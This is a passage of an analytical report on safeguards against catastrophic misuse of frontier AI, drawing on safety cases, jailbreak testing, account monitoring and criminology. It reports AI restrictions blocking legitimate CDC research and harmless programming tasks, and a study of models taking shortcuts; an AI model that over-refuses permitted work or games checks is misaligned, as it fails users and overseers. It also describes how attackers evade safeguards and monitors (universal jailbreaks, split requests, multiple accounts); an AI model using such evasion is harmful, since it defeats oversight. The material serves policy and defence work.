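Because such methods can appear at any time, the hypothetical developer keeps testing while the assistant is in use. Its red team also looks for methods that other people have found. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail because of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any harmful request. Novices still need time to carry out their projects, so the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, and a one-month response would be quick enough.

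It would be too slow for an attack that takes days or needs only a few answers, and they leave such attacks as an open problem. The problem is already serious in cybersecurity. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in just over five hours, without human help. This suggests that a developer can't count on attackers needing months, but it doesn't show that a customer could do the same to a real company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the model's safeguards were off.

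### Matching safeguards to capability

A developer could also set a minimum strength for its safeguards instead of recalculating expected harm for every release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark, and a key control indicator is a measurable sign of protection, such as the number of conversations each month in which users get past the safeguards. When the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must meet a corresponding target.

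Developers already use capability thresholds, which are one kind of risk indicator. Campos and colleagues add a measured target for the safeguards and a stated risk tolerance, the level of risk that society will accept. Any two of the three determine the third. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench must have a certain level of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. A developer whose safeguards fall short of the target must pause development until they meet it.

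In the invented example above, a tolerance of 30 added deaths a year gives the minimum for the safeguards:

$$\text{required reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{added risk without safeguards}} = 1 - \frac{30}{135} \approx 78\%$$

If a better model would add ten times as much risk without safeguards, the safeguards would have to remove about 98 per cent of that risk, rather than 78 per cent, to keep the remaining risk the same.

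Safeguards don't automatically get stronger as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that differences in general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The effort developers put into their defences mattered more.

Paired indicators are easy to check, since anyone with access can measure both. But whoever sets the pairs has to estimate how much risk corresponds to each benchmark score, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge is still hard to do. If the estimate is wrong, a developer can meet every target and still exceed the risk tolerance.

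### One attacker among 10 million users

Many developers also monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and they face the same base-rate problem as the agency that tests job applicants for spies. Suppose a service has 10 million users, one of whom is planning an attack. The monitor has a 95 per cent chance of flagging the attacker and a 0.1 per cent chance of flagging any innocent user. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged user is the attacker is

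$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}500}$$

Perfect detection would improve this only to one in 10,000, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would improve it to about one in 1,050.

Counting flags doesn't reveal how many attackers there are, either. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 from one period to the next by chance, so the developer wouldn't notice even 20 additional flags.

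Repeated behaviour is more informative. The developer could act only on users whom the monitor flags on three separate days. It would still have an 86 per cent chance of catching the attacker and, if false alarms were random, would almost never act on an innocent user.

In practice, the same users tend to cause false alarms repeatedly. A virologist who triggers the monitor on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday. Suppose 1,000 users are specialists who each have a 50 per cent chance of being flagged on any day. They cause only 500 of the 10,000 false alarms on one day, but about 125 of the specialists will be flagged three days running. An account flagged on all three days then has about a one in 150 chance of belonging to the attacker.

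Human reviewers can read 126 accounts carefully, which would be much harder with 10,000. Suppose they clear 90 per cent of the specialists and mistakenly clear the attacker 10 per cent of the time. Suppose too that the developer has checked the identity and employer of 900 of the specialists and moved them to a separate service:

| Safeguards in use | Innocent users still under suspicion | Chance of catching the attacker | Chance that a suspect is the attacker |
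|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 10,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,500 |
| Flags on three days | 125 | 86% | 1 in 150 |
| Three flags and human review | 12.5 | 77% | 1 in 17 |
| Three flags, human review and identity checks | 1.25 | 77% | 1 in 2.6 |

The last row is good enough to justify a serious investigation, but the developer now misses the attacker almost a quarter of the time. It may miss more, because an attacker who needs only one answer will never be flagged three times, and one who knows about the rule can use several accounts. Identity checks make it harder to use several accounts or to open a new one after a ban. But they also give trusted insiders better access, and the biodefence scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have passed them.

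All these figures assume that there is one attacker. If there is none, every suspect is innocent, however many stages the developer adds. The developer can't tell which is true, so its response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Refusing one answer does little harm to most users, so a one in 10,500 chance may justify it when the possible harm is enormous, but that chance doesn't justify calling the police. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case suspends an account, then warns the user, then bans the account, and has a person review the worst cases before reporting anyone to the authorities.

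OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts behave, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But refusals can also do harm. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions interfered with work by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Without that figure, a developer could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request.

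### How strong are current safeguards?

By late 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding them had become harder. Experts needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours with another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would take much longer. But some new models were still open to simple attacks, and safeguards against most other kinds of misuse were weaker than those for biology. In 2026, AISI's red team got past the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

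Seven hours is about 40 times as long as 10 minutes, but it is short compared with a project that takes months. A universal jailbreak can also be reused, so the attacker makes most of the effort only once. In the invented example, safeguards worked because they slowed down every request. A single delay of a few days would hardly change the chance of success after nine months. To keep slowing attackers down, the developer has to find the jailbreak and repair the weakness, or keep banning the people who use it.

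Testers can also express the strength of safeguards as the dollar cost of breaking them. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks of publicly documented types against each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

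The three-over-n rule is more useful here than it was for catastrophes, because testers can run more attacks instead of waiting decades for more data. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and none produced a universal jailbreak for the two stronger models. This result is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3 per cent for attacks of that kind. If the testers ran 10,000 attacks and none succeeded, the limit would be ten times lower.

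They don't claim the two stronger models are secure. They left out more complex attacks and didn't check whether the answers would have helped an attacker. The prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's own tools, so they are only a rough guide to difficulty. Some of the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could afford even $14,200.

As in the two-route example, an attacker can switch to whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards. If one developer's safeguards cost $14,200 to get round and another's cost $58, strengthening the first set does little for public safety, so a regulator should look at the whole market as well as at each company's safety case.

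A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to interpret a successful attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. In June, the government nevertheless barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic complied by disabling it for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that the order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards.

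Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a model can resist universal jailbreaks and still have narrower weaknesses. They had no agreed scale for judging how serious this weakness was, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* called for a shared standard. The government lifted the restrictions after two weeks. Anthropic had added a new filter, which also blocked harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

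### What safeguard tests can miss

The testers may be less able or less motivated than real attackers. To reduce this risk, Clymer and colleagues want red-team members who are more skilled than novices, earn large sums for success and own no shares in the developer. But a small team can still miss a jailbreak that a large group of outsiders finds. If each of 20 testers has a 1 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, the team has an 18 per cent chance. A thousand outsiders, each a tenth as likely to succeed, have a 63 per cent chance, and whoever finds one may publish the method.

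Some outsiders would rather report what they find, but developers can make this difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe confidentiality agreements, inconsistent reporting channels and companies with an incentive to play down the findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the two have an interest in better terms for testers, but also direct experience of the problem.

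A test result also goes out of date. The 10-minute result in AISI's comparison relied on a weakness that was already public, which shows how little protection remains when a developer leaves such a flaw unrepaired. So a good score at release is weak evidence about the model's safeguards six months later, unless the developer keeps testing and repairing them.

Developers usually combine several layers of protection, and the benefit depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose three layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks. One attack in 1,000 gets through if their failures are independent, but one in 10 does if the same attacks defeat all three. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases, so the developer has to test the layers together. FAR.AI attributes the success of the two stronger models to several independent layers. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio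 Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes no claim about which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

Most of these layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. People can then run the model on their own computers, cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't ban them or fix weaknesses in their copies. Removing dangerous material from the training data may offer more lasting protection, but AISI considers it unclear how well this works in practice.

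AISI's 2025 report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, safeguards on a closed model mainly delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and governments can use the delay to strengthen other defences. Once a freely available model gives attackers the same help, the baseline for a safety case rises, so the closed model's developer can meet the threshold more easily even though the total risk is higher.

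## What is the criminological case for combining rules with risk-based controls?

A developer that monitors accounts tries to pick out a few dangerous people from millions of harmless ones. Criminologists have long studied a different approach, making a crime harder for anyone who might attempt it. A fixed rule can do this even if nobody can estimate the risk from any particular person.

No criminologist appears to have published a full argument for combining fixed rules with risk-based controls on frontier AI. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) cites a division of AI crime into crimes with AI, against AI and by AI. Some of the newest work concerns crimes by AI, including *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which tests whether an AI model takes fewer shortcuts after receiving a note that a human auditor reviews every file change.

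The closest work on human misuse is Fiorinelli and Zucca's *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (2025). They argue that generative AI lets people with little technical skill commit offences alone that once required help from a criminal group, and that measures against misuse should complement prosecution and cybersecurity law. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* reports a discussion of AI-generated abuse imagery in which participants agreed that neither self-regulation nor a ban on open-source development would be enough. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* also doubts that any single approach will be enough. These sources favour using several controls, but none compares fixed rules with risk scores. The case for combining them has to come from research on burglary, hijacking and money laundering, so applying it to frontier AI is an inference.

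### Making a crime harder for everyone

Rational choice theory, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke set out in *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986), holds that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, however hastily. A burglar who walks past a house because a dog is barking has made a choice of this kind. In a simple version, someone commits a crime if

$$p\,v > e + q\,k$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $v$ is the value of success to the offender, $e$ is the effort, $q$ is the chance of punishment and $k$ is how bad the punishment would be. Suppose a thief values success at 10, has an even chance of it, and faces an effort of 2 and an expected punishment of 1. The thief goes ahead, because 5 is more than 3. A control that doubles both the effort and the expected punishment raises the total cost to 6, and the thief gives up.

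The defender doesn't have to know who the thief is, or even whether there is one. A single control deters everyone for whom the crime was barely worthwhile. How many crimes it prevents depends on how many such people there are, but the defender doesn't need to know that to install it.

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, holds that crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Cohen and Felson used it to explain why burglary in the United States rose in the 1960s while people were getting richer. More homes stood empty during the day, and more of them contained light, valuable goods, so burglary could rise even if the number of people willing to steal stayed the same. A guardian can be a police officer, a neighbour or a shop assistant. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* summarises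 research on deterrence as showing that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, which is why a visible guardian should work.

Situational crime prevention applies both theories by changing the places, products and procedures that offenders rely on. Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) describes two countries' rules requiring steering locks on cars. West Germany required them on all cars, old and new, and car theft fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. The locks were much the same, so their benefit to the public depended on whether the rule left thieves an easy alternative.

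### Do offenders go elsewhere?

The British thieves are an example of displacement. Offenders can also switch to another method, place or time. If they always did, making crimes harder to commit would shift crime without reducing it.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention projects, which contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or at times that the project didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where a new control ends. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare the two, fewer crimes usually moved to another area than were prevented.

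The review is good evidence that displacement does not always cancel the benefit. It is weaker evidence that displacement is rare, because researchers usually look for it in neighbouring streets and among similar crimes. A burglar who took up fraud would probably not appear in the data. Most of the projects also dealt with common offences, committed by people who may have had no strong reason to persist.

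Terrorists seem to switch more readily. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and tested whether they shifted when governments introduced new defences. Its statistical model let the number of each type of attack depend on earlier numbers of every type. After American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on its buildings fell but assassinations of officials and soldiers outside them increased.

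*Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (Gutfraind, 2010) cites further studies that found this pattern and models how groups choose a country to attack. A group usually picks the option with the lowest cost but sometimes misjudges, so the probability of choosing an option with cost $c$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $\lambda$ represents how well informed the group is. In the model, stopping foreign plots against the United States increases the threat to other countries.

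That result depends partly on the assumption that groups never give up. Gutfraind's model allows a group to abandon its plan, but his main estimates rule this out, so every attack deterred in one country happens in another. Suppose a group has three equally attractive options, attacking A, attacking B or giving up, and a new defence makes it choose A only about 37 per cent as often as each of the others. The chance of an attack on B rises from 33 to 42 per cent, but the chance of any attack falls from 67 to 58 per cent. If giving up is impossible, the chance of an attack on B rises from 50 to 73 per cent and the chance of any attack stays at 100 per cent. The effect of a defence on the total risk therefore depends heavily on how often determined groups give up, and data on completed attacks provide little evidence of this.

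Even complete displacement can be worthwhile if the new crime does less harm. Suppose a rule makes a group abandon a biological attack with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people and plant a bomb instead, with a 50 per cent chance of killing 20. The number of attacks is the same, but expected deaths fall from 1,000 to 10. Displacement to an equally dangerous method would bring no such gain, so the benefit of a rule depends on which alternatives it leaves open.

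### A score that attackers can learn

Suppose a company has enough staff to examine 8 per cent of its customers closely, and a close examination always identifies an attacker. If the staff choose customers at random, they catch 8 per cent of attackers.

A risk score can do much better. Suppose it flags 6 per cent of customers, and half of all attackers are among them. After examining everyone flagged, the staff can still examine 2 per cent of all customers, which is about 2.1 per cent of those whom the score didn't flag. They catch

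$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.021 \approx 51\%$$

of attackers, more than six times as many as with random checks. But an attacker who learns how to score low faces only the 2.1 per cent chance, about a quarter of the chance under random checks.

Attackers can beat a risk score without knowing how it works. In *Carnival Booth* (2002), Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss described how a terrorist group could defeat a system that selected airline passengers for extra searches. Its members would take several harmless flights and note who was searched. The group would then assign the attack to a member the system had never picked. The group learns something about the score from every harmless flight without revealing anything to the airline.

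Even if a share $g$ of attackers learn to score low, the company still catches $0.51 - 0.49g$ of all attackers, which is more than 8 per cent unless $g$ is above 88 per cent. For ordinary fraud, where most offenders are careless and each does limited damage, the company should probably use the score.

The answer changes if the attackers who adapt are also the most dangerous. If only a fifth of attackers learn to score low, but each would do 50 times as much harm as each of the others, that fifth accounts for about 93 per cent of the potential harm. The score would still catch 41 per cent of attackers, but those caught would account for only about 6 per cent of the potential harm, a smaller share than random checks would catch.

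The company can protect itself by setting a minimum level of checking that doesn't depend on the score. One option is to have staff examine at least 5 per cent of low-scoring customers. This uses 4.7 of the 8 percentage points of capacity, leaving enough to examine 55 per cent of the customers flagged. Another is a basic check on everybody, such as verifying their identity. Suppose this takes a fiftieth of the effort of a close examination and stops 30 per cent of attackers, whatever their score. Checking everyone then takes a quarter of the capacity, and the rest is just enough to examine the 6 per cent of customers who are flagged.

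| Use of the same capacity | Catches attackers who don't adapt | Catches attackers who score low |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks only | 8% | 8% |
| Score, then random checks | 51% | 2.1% |
| Score, with at least 5% of low scorers examined | 30% | 5% |
| Basic check on everyone, then score | 65% | 30% |

Increasing the number of random checks raises the chance of catching an adaptive attacker by about 3 percentage points but lowers the chance of catching any other attacker by 21 points. The basic check does better against both groups, and at this price it would be worthwhile even if it stopped only 2.2 per cent of attackers.

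That conclusion assumes that people who can fool the score are no better than others at passing the basic check. A well-organised group might do both, and would then face no further obstacle in the last row of the table. The company would therefore have to keep some random checks. It should also choose a basic requirement that is hard to meet even when attackers know about it in advance, such as a visit in person rather than a form where anyone can tick the right box.

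Random checks are also more useful against an attacker who has to come back repeatedly. If the company draws a new sample each time, an attacker with a low score who needs 20 transactions has a 35 per cent chance of being examined at least once under the original scoring plan, and a 64 per cent chance with the 5 per cent minimum.

Random checks can also show how many attackers the score misses, if attackers are fairly common. With 10 million customers, the company would examine about 200,000 low scorers at random. If one low scorer in 1,000 were a fraudster, it would find about 200 and learn that its score had a serious gap. But if it looked for would-be mass murderers and found none, there could still be up to about 140 among the remaining customers, by the three-over-n rule. Random checks are therefore a much better test of a fraud score than of a score for catastrophic misuse.

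### Harcourt's argument against prediction

In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt objects to using statistical forecasts, even accurate ones, to decide whom the police search and how long prisoners serve. His central argument is that when the police concentrate on a group with a high rate of offending, they may deter some of its members, but everyone else becomes less likely to be caught. If people outside the group respond more strongly to this change in policing than those inside it, total crime goes up.

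For example, a hypothetical town has 1,000 people in a group with a high rate of offending and 9,000 in a group with a low rate. The police can carry out 1,000 searches, and searching an offender always exposes them.

| | Even searches | Targeted searches |
|---|---|---|
| Share of small group searched | 10% | 55% |
| Share of large group searched | 10% | 5% |
| Offenders in small group | 100 | 80 |
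| Offenders in large group | 180 | 225 |
| All offenders | 280 | 305 |
| Offenders caught | 28 | 55 |
| Share of those caught who belong to small group | 36% | 80% |

With targeted searches, there are 25 more offenders than before, even though the police catch nearly twice as many. The number caught is therefore a misleading measure of success. The arrest records are also misleading, because the small group now accounts for 80 per cent of the people caught but only 26 per cent of the offenders. If the police use these records to plan next year's searches, they will concentrate on the small group even more. Harcourt calls this a ratchet. He thinks the authorities should start from a presumption against prediction, and he favours random selection instead.

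The argument is valid, but it depends on how each group responds, which researchers rarely know. If the number of offenders in the large group had risen to 195 instead of 225, targeting would have reduced crime. Harcourt gives reasons to expect groups with high offending rates to respond less, such as their having fewer legal ways to earn a living, but that is a claim about particular groups and crimes.

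The comparison also depends on whether a search stops the crime or only leads to punishment. If each search in the example stops the offence, 252 offences succeed with even searches and 250 with targeted ones, so targeting is no worse. Stopping the act is the main aim with catastrophic misuse, which weakens Harcourt's case for relying on random selection alone. His point about records is harder to dismiss, because a company that examines only the customers its score flags will find attackers only among them and may conclude that the score is excellent.

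### From rules to risk in banking

Banks have used both rules and risk-based controls on a very large scale to detect money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as legal income. Governments need their help because banks see the transactions. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares how the United States and the Netherlands moved from fixed reporting rules towards relying on banks' judgement.

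The main American rule required banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000. It was clear and treated everyone alike, but criminals also knew the limit and could divide a large sum into deposits just below it, a practice known as smurfing. In 1996 the government therefore added a second report, for any activity that a bank found suspicious, while keeping the fixed rule in force. It left "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't be sure what would attract attention.

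Together, the two reports have an advantage that neither has alone. A launderer who wants to deposit $1 million in cash without triggering the fixed rule has to make at least 100 deposits. If bank staff have a 2 per cent chance of finding each one suspicious, independently of the others, the chance that they notice at least one is 87 per cent. Without the fixed rule, the launderer could make a single deposit with a 2 per cent chance of being noticed. The rule therefore helps even when it doesn't catch the launderer directly, because evading it is laborious and creates a pattern that someone with discretion can recognise.

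People who misuse AI also split their requests into smaller pieces. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave more help when testers split a request into harmless-looking questions than when they stated a malicious purpose.

The move to judgement was supposed to reduce the number of useless reports. But in the United States, reports of suspicious activity from banks and similar institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007, and Unger and van Waarden say that their quality declined. Előd Takáts offered an explanation in a 2007 paper on "crying wolf". A bank that fails to report a launderer may have to pay a large fine, while an unnecessary report costs it little. If the fine is $F$ and a report costs $c$, the bank will report any transaction whose probability of being criminal is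 above $c/F$. If a report costs $50, this threshold is 1 per cent with a fine of $5,000 and 0.01 per cent with a fine of $500,000.

When banks file more reports, investigators may catch fewer launderers. Suppose banks file 1,000 reports that include 100 launderers, and investigators have time to read 1,000. They find all 100 launderers. After fines increase, the banks file 50,000 reports that include 150 launderers. The investigators can now read only one report in 50, and if they choose at random they find three launderers on average. In the extreme case, a bank that reports every transaction gives the government no indication of which ones are suspicious. Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report, to give banks a reason to leave out the weakest cases.

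The Netherlands seemed to avoid the problem. It added a subjective criterion in 2005, and reports, excluding money transfers, fell from 50,631 that year to 25,093 in 2007. Banks based 94 per cent of their reports on the new criterion, and the authorities examined the banks' reports and judged nearly half of them suspicious. Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to legal culture. American banks expected litigation and punishment, whereas Dutch banks and officials were used to settling matters informally.

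The comparison has several weaknesses. The Netherlands raised its fixed threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000 at the same time, which would have cut the number of reports anyway. Money transfers made up 88 per cent of Dutch reports in 2007, and the total including them rose that year, largely because two big transfer companies had come under the reporting duty. The American figures begin four years after the new report was introduced, and they cover a period in which the law was tightened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Dutch exception also seems not to have lasted. The Dutch central bank, DNB, later wrote that reports of unusual transactions by banks had "risen sharply" as banks worked harder to comply with the law.

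Nobody knows which approach reduces money laundering more. In a 2018 article, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday found that governments and international bodies had made very little effort to establish whether the anti-money-laundering system achieves its aims, as opposed to whether countries have the right laws and procedures. Since nobody can observe how much money criminals launder, a rise in reports could mean more laundering, better detection or banks becoming more cautious. More recent research by Nazzari and Reuter, cited in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025), found little evidence that laundering has become more difficult or costly.

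Banking therefore provides good evidence of how companies and criminals respond to rules and to discretion, but not of which approach prevents more crime, even though money launderers act every day and banks have filed millions of reports about them.

### The price of a fixed rule

The most obvious objection to fixed rules is their cost. American banks filed more than 37 million reports under the $10,000 rule between 2004 and 2006, although Unger and van Waarden cite experts who consider the reports banks file at their own discretion much more important for enforcement. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (1978), the economist William Landes estimated that screening all airline passengers cost an extra $194 million between 1973 and 1976, or between $3 million and $9 million for each hijacking it deterred, not counting the passengers' time. He considered the screening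 very effective but enormously expensive.

Spending $9 million to prevent a hijacking may be too much if the passengers would have been unharmed, but very little if it would have ended like those of 2001. The value of a fixed rule depends on the worst thing it might prevent, and for catastrophic misuse that could justify a considerable burden. But people can justify almost any burden this way if nobody asks whether the rule works. A requirement that everyone meets once with little effort is easier to defend than a burdensome one that interrupts people every day.

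Fixed rules also encourage people to follow the procedure without thinking about its purpose. Unger and van Waarden give the example of a grandmother who buys her grandson a car with €20,000 in cash that she kept under her pillow. The purchase is unusual, but nobody who heard the story would suspect her of laundering money. A clerk who reports everything above a threshold can report her purchase without asking about it, and may pay no attention to a more unusual transaction below the threshold.

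Companies can respond by turning away customers who are troublesome to check. In 2022 the Dutch central bank called for a more risk-based approach, partly to reduce such "undesirable side effects" (Hearst, 2022, *Dutch Central Bank calls for money laundering fight to be ‘more focused’*). Nearly two decades after the Netherlands began to rely on judgement, the central bank still thought banks were focusing too much on people who posed little danger. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* reports figures from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, that put the cost of such controls at nearly $700 a person in the United Kingdom, with about two-thirds coming from checking and monitoring customers.

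Attackers can plan around a rule they know, as smurfing shows, but knowing the rule helps them less when it requires something they can't easily fake. A passenger who knows about the metal detector still can't carry a gun through it. Hijackers could, however, switch to non-metal weapons, and Gutfraind notes that terrorists later adopted explosives that the scanners couldn't detect.

Rules can also become obsolete because most use a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for the real concern, as cash above $10,000 stands in for criminal money. If prices rise sevenfold, the same limit covers purchases that would once have cost about $1,400, and banks report far more innocent people. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes how careless drafting or new technology can stop a proxy from working, leaving a rule ineffective or even harmful, and discusses limits on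 the computing power used to train AI as a possible case. A risk score can adapt faster, at least if someone keeps testing it. A regulator can reduce the problem by giving each rule an expiry date or a fixed time for review, though this makes the rules less certain.

Risk-based controls also rest on assumptions that can fail. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) points out that risk-based regulation assumes controls don't fundamentally change the behaviour of the system they apply to. If attackers study the risk score, that assumption is false from the start. Unger and van Waarden also doubt that a system based on judgement can stay that way, because companies will litigate what counts as good judgement and the courts will gradually produce a new set of precise rules.

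### Rare attackers with a cause

Most of this evidence concerns people who want money and want to avoid prison. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people may accept death and may spend years on a single attempt. In the inequality for rational choice, such a person places a much higher value, $v$, on success. If $v$ is 1,000 instead of 10, an even chance of success is worth 500, and doubling the costs from 3 to 6 does not change the decision to attack.

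Reducing the chance of success still works. If a control lowers it from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the attempt is worth only 5 and the attacker has reason to give up. Controls that make an attack likely to fail should therefore matter more for such people than controls that mainly threaten punishment. Clarke and Graeme Newman applied the same reasoning to terrorism in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006). They argued that governments should concentrate on the opportunities terrorists need (targets, weapons, tools and facilitating conditions) because these are easier to identify and change than motives. An AI model that helped with an attack would be a tool in this sense.

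People with a strong motive don't always look for another method when one becomes harder to use. Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) studied suicide in England and Wales during the years when suppliers were making household gas less toxic. Annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, and few people seem to have turned to other methods, although some were available. This is strong evidence that opportunity matters even when a person's life is at stake. But a suicidal crisis often passes, whereas a group that plans an attack for months has time to find a way round an obstacle. Like the terrorists in Enders and Sandler's data, Aum Shinrikyo switched methods, using a chemical weapon after failing with biological ones.

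In *The Character of Harms* (2008), Malcolm Sparrow, a former detective who studies regulation at Harvard, addresses both deliberate and rare harms. Some harms involve conscious opponents, his term for adaptive attackers such as thieves, hackers and terrorists. Authorities have to keep learning how these opponents see the defences, because a control that worked last year may fail once its success has led them to adapt. Sparrow discusses catastrophic harms separately because they happen too seldom for their frequency to guide the authorities. He recommends working on earlier steps in the chain of events that could lead to a catastrophe. These steps happen more often and can be treated as problems in their own right.

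An agency worried about biological attacks could, for instance, count how often undercover buyers obtain controlled materials with false papers. If they succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts last year and 3 of 100 this year, the agency would have good evidence that one obstacle had become stronger. It could also use the results to improve both the fixed requirement for papers and the judgement of the staff who check them.

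Conscious opponents make even these measurements harder to interpret. An undercover test shows only how sellers respond to tricks the agency has thought of. If the agency counted real attempts to buy with false papers, a fall in that number might mean that fewer people were trying, or that buyers had found a supplier who never asks for papers.

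## How would rules and risk-based controls be combined for frontier AI?

A person who wanted to use AI to help cause an epidemic would probably have to deal with several companies, including an AI developer and suppliers of laboratory materials. Each company could apply some fixed requirements to every customer and look more closely at customers who seem risky. Nobody appears to have published a complete scheme for this, but researchers, lawyers and legislators have proposed its parts separately, often to address other problems.

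### The layers

One possible fixed rule would apply outside the AI industry. The opinion essay *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026) proposes starting with the physical steps towards a biological weapon, for example by requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening means comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the buyer is. Suppliers can do this without knowing whether the buyer has used AI.

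Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending banking's "know your customer" checks to companies that rent out computing power for training AI. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Under the proposal, they would identify every customer who used more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. This combines a fixed rule for checking identity with risk-based reporting. An AI developer could use the same combination for people who want a version of a model with fewer restrictions on biology or hacking.

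Other fixed rules would require the developer to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, give every model that crosses a capability threshold safeguards of a minimum strength, protect the model's weights from theft, and report serious incidents. A thief who had the weights could run the model without any safeguards. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that a user banned by one company can move to another company's model, and calls for a central system to warn the other developers.

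Risk-based controls would supplement these rules. Ben_N favours tiered access, in which people who defend against attacks get a powerful model before others do. A developer could also monitor some accounts more closely than others, and reserve expensive laboratory trials for models that do well on cheap tests.

| Control | Type | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Fixed | Which sequences are dangerous, and which suppliers don't screen |
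| Customer identification | Fixed | Which services are sensitive, and whether documents are genuine |
| Minimum safeguards and security | Fixed | How much effort it takes to get past them |
| Testing before release | Fixed | Which capabilities matter, and whether the tests reveal them |
| Incident reporting | Fixed | What counts as an incident, and that one has happened |
| Tiered access | Risk-based | Which applicants are more likely to misuse the model |
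| Closer monitoring | Risk-based | Which behaviour distinguishes attackers from honest users |
| Stricter tests for some models | Risk-based | Roughly how capable each model is |

Tiered access and closer monitoring depend on information about people's intentions, which is the hardest kind to get. Stricter tests for more capable models are also risk-based, but they are much easier to defend because they require information only about the model.

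### One request, with the wrong score

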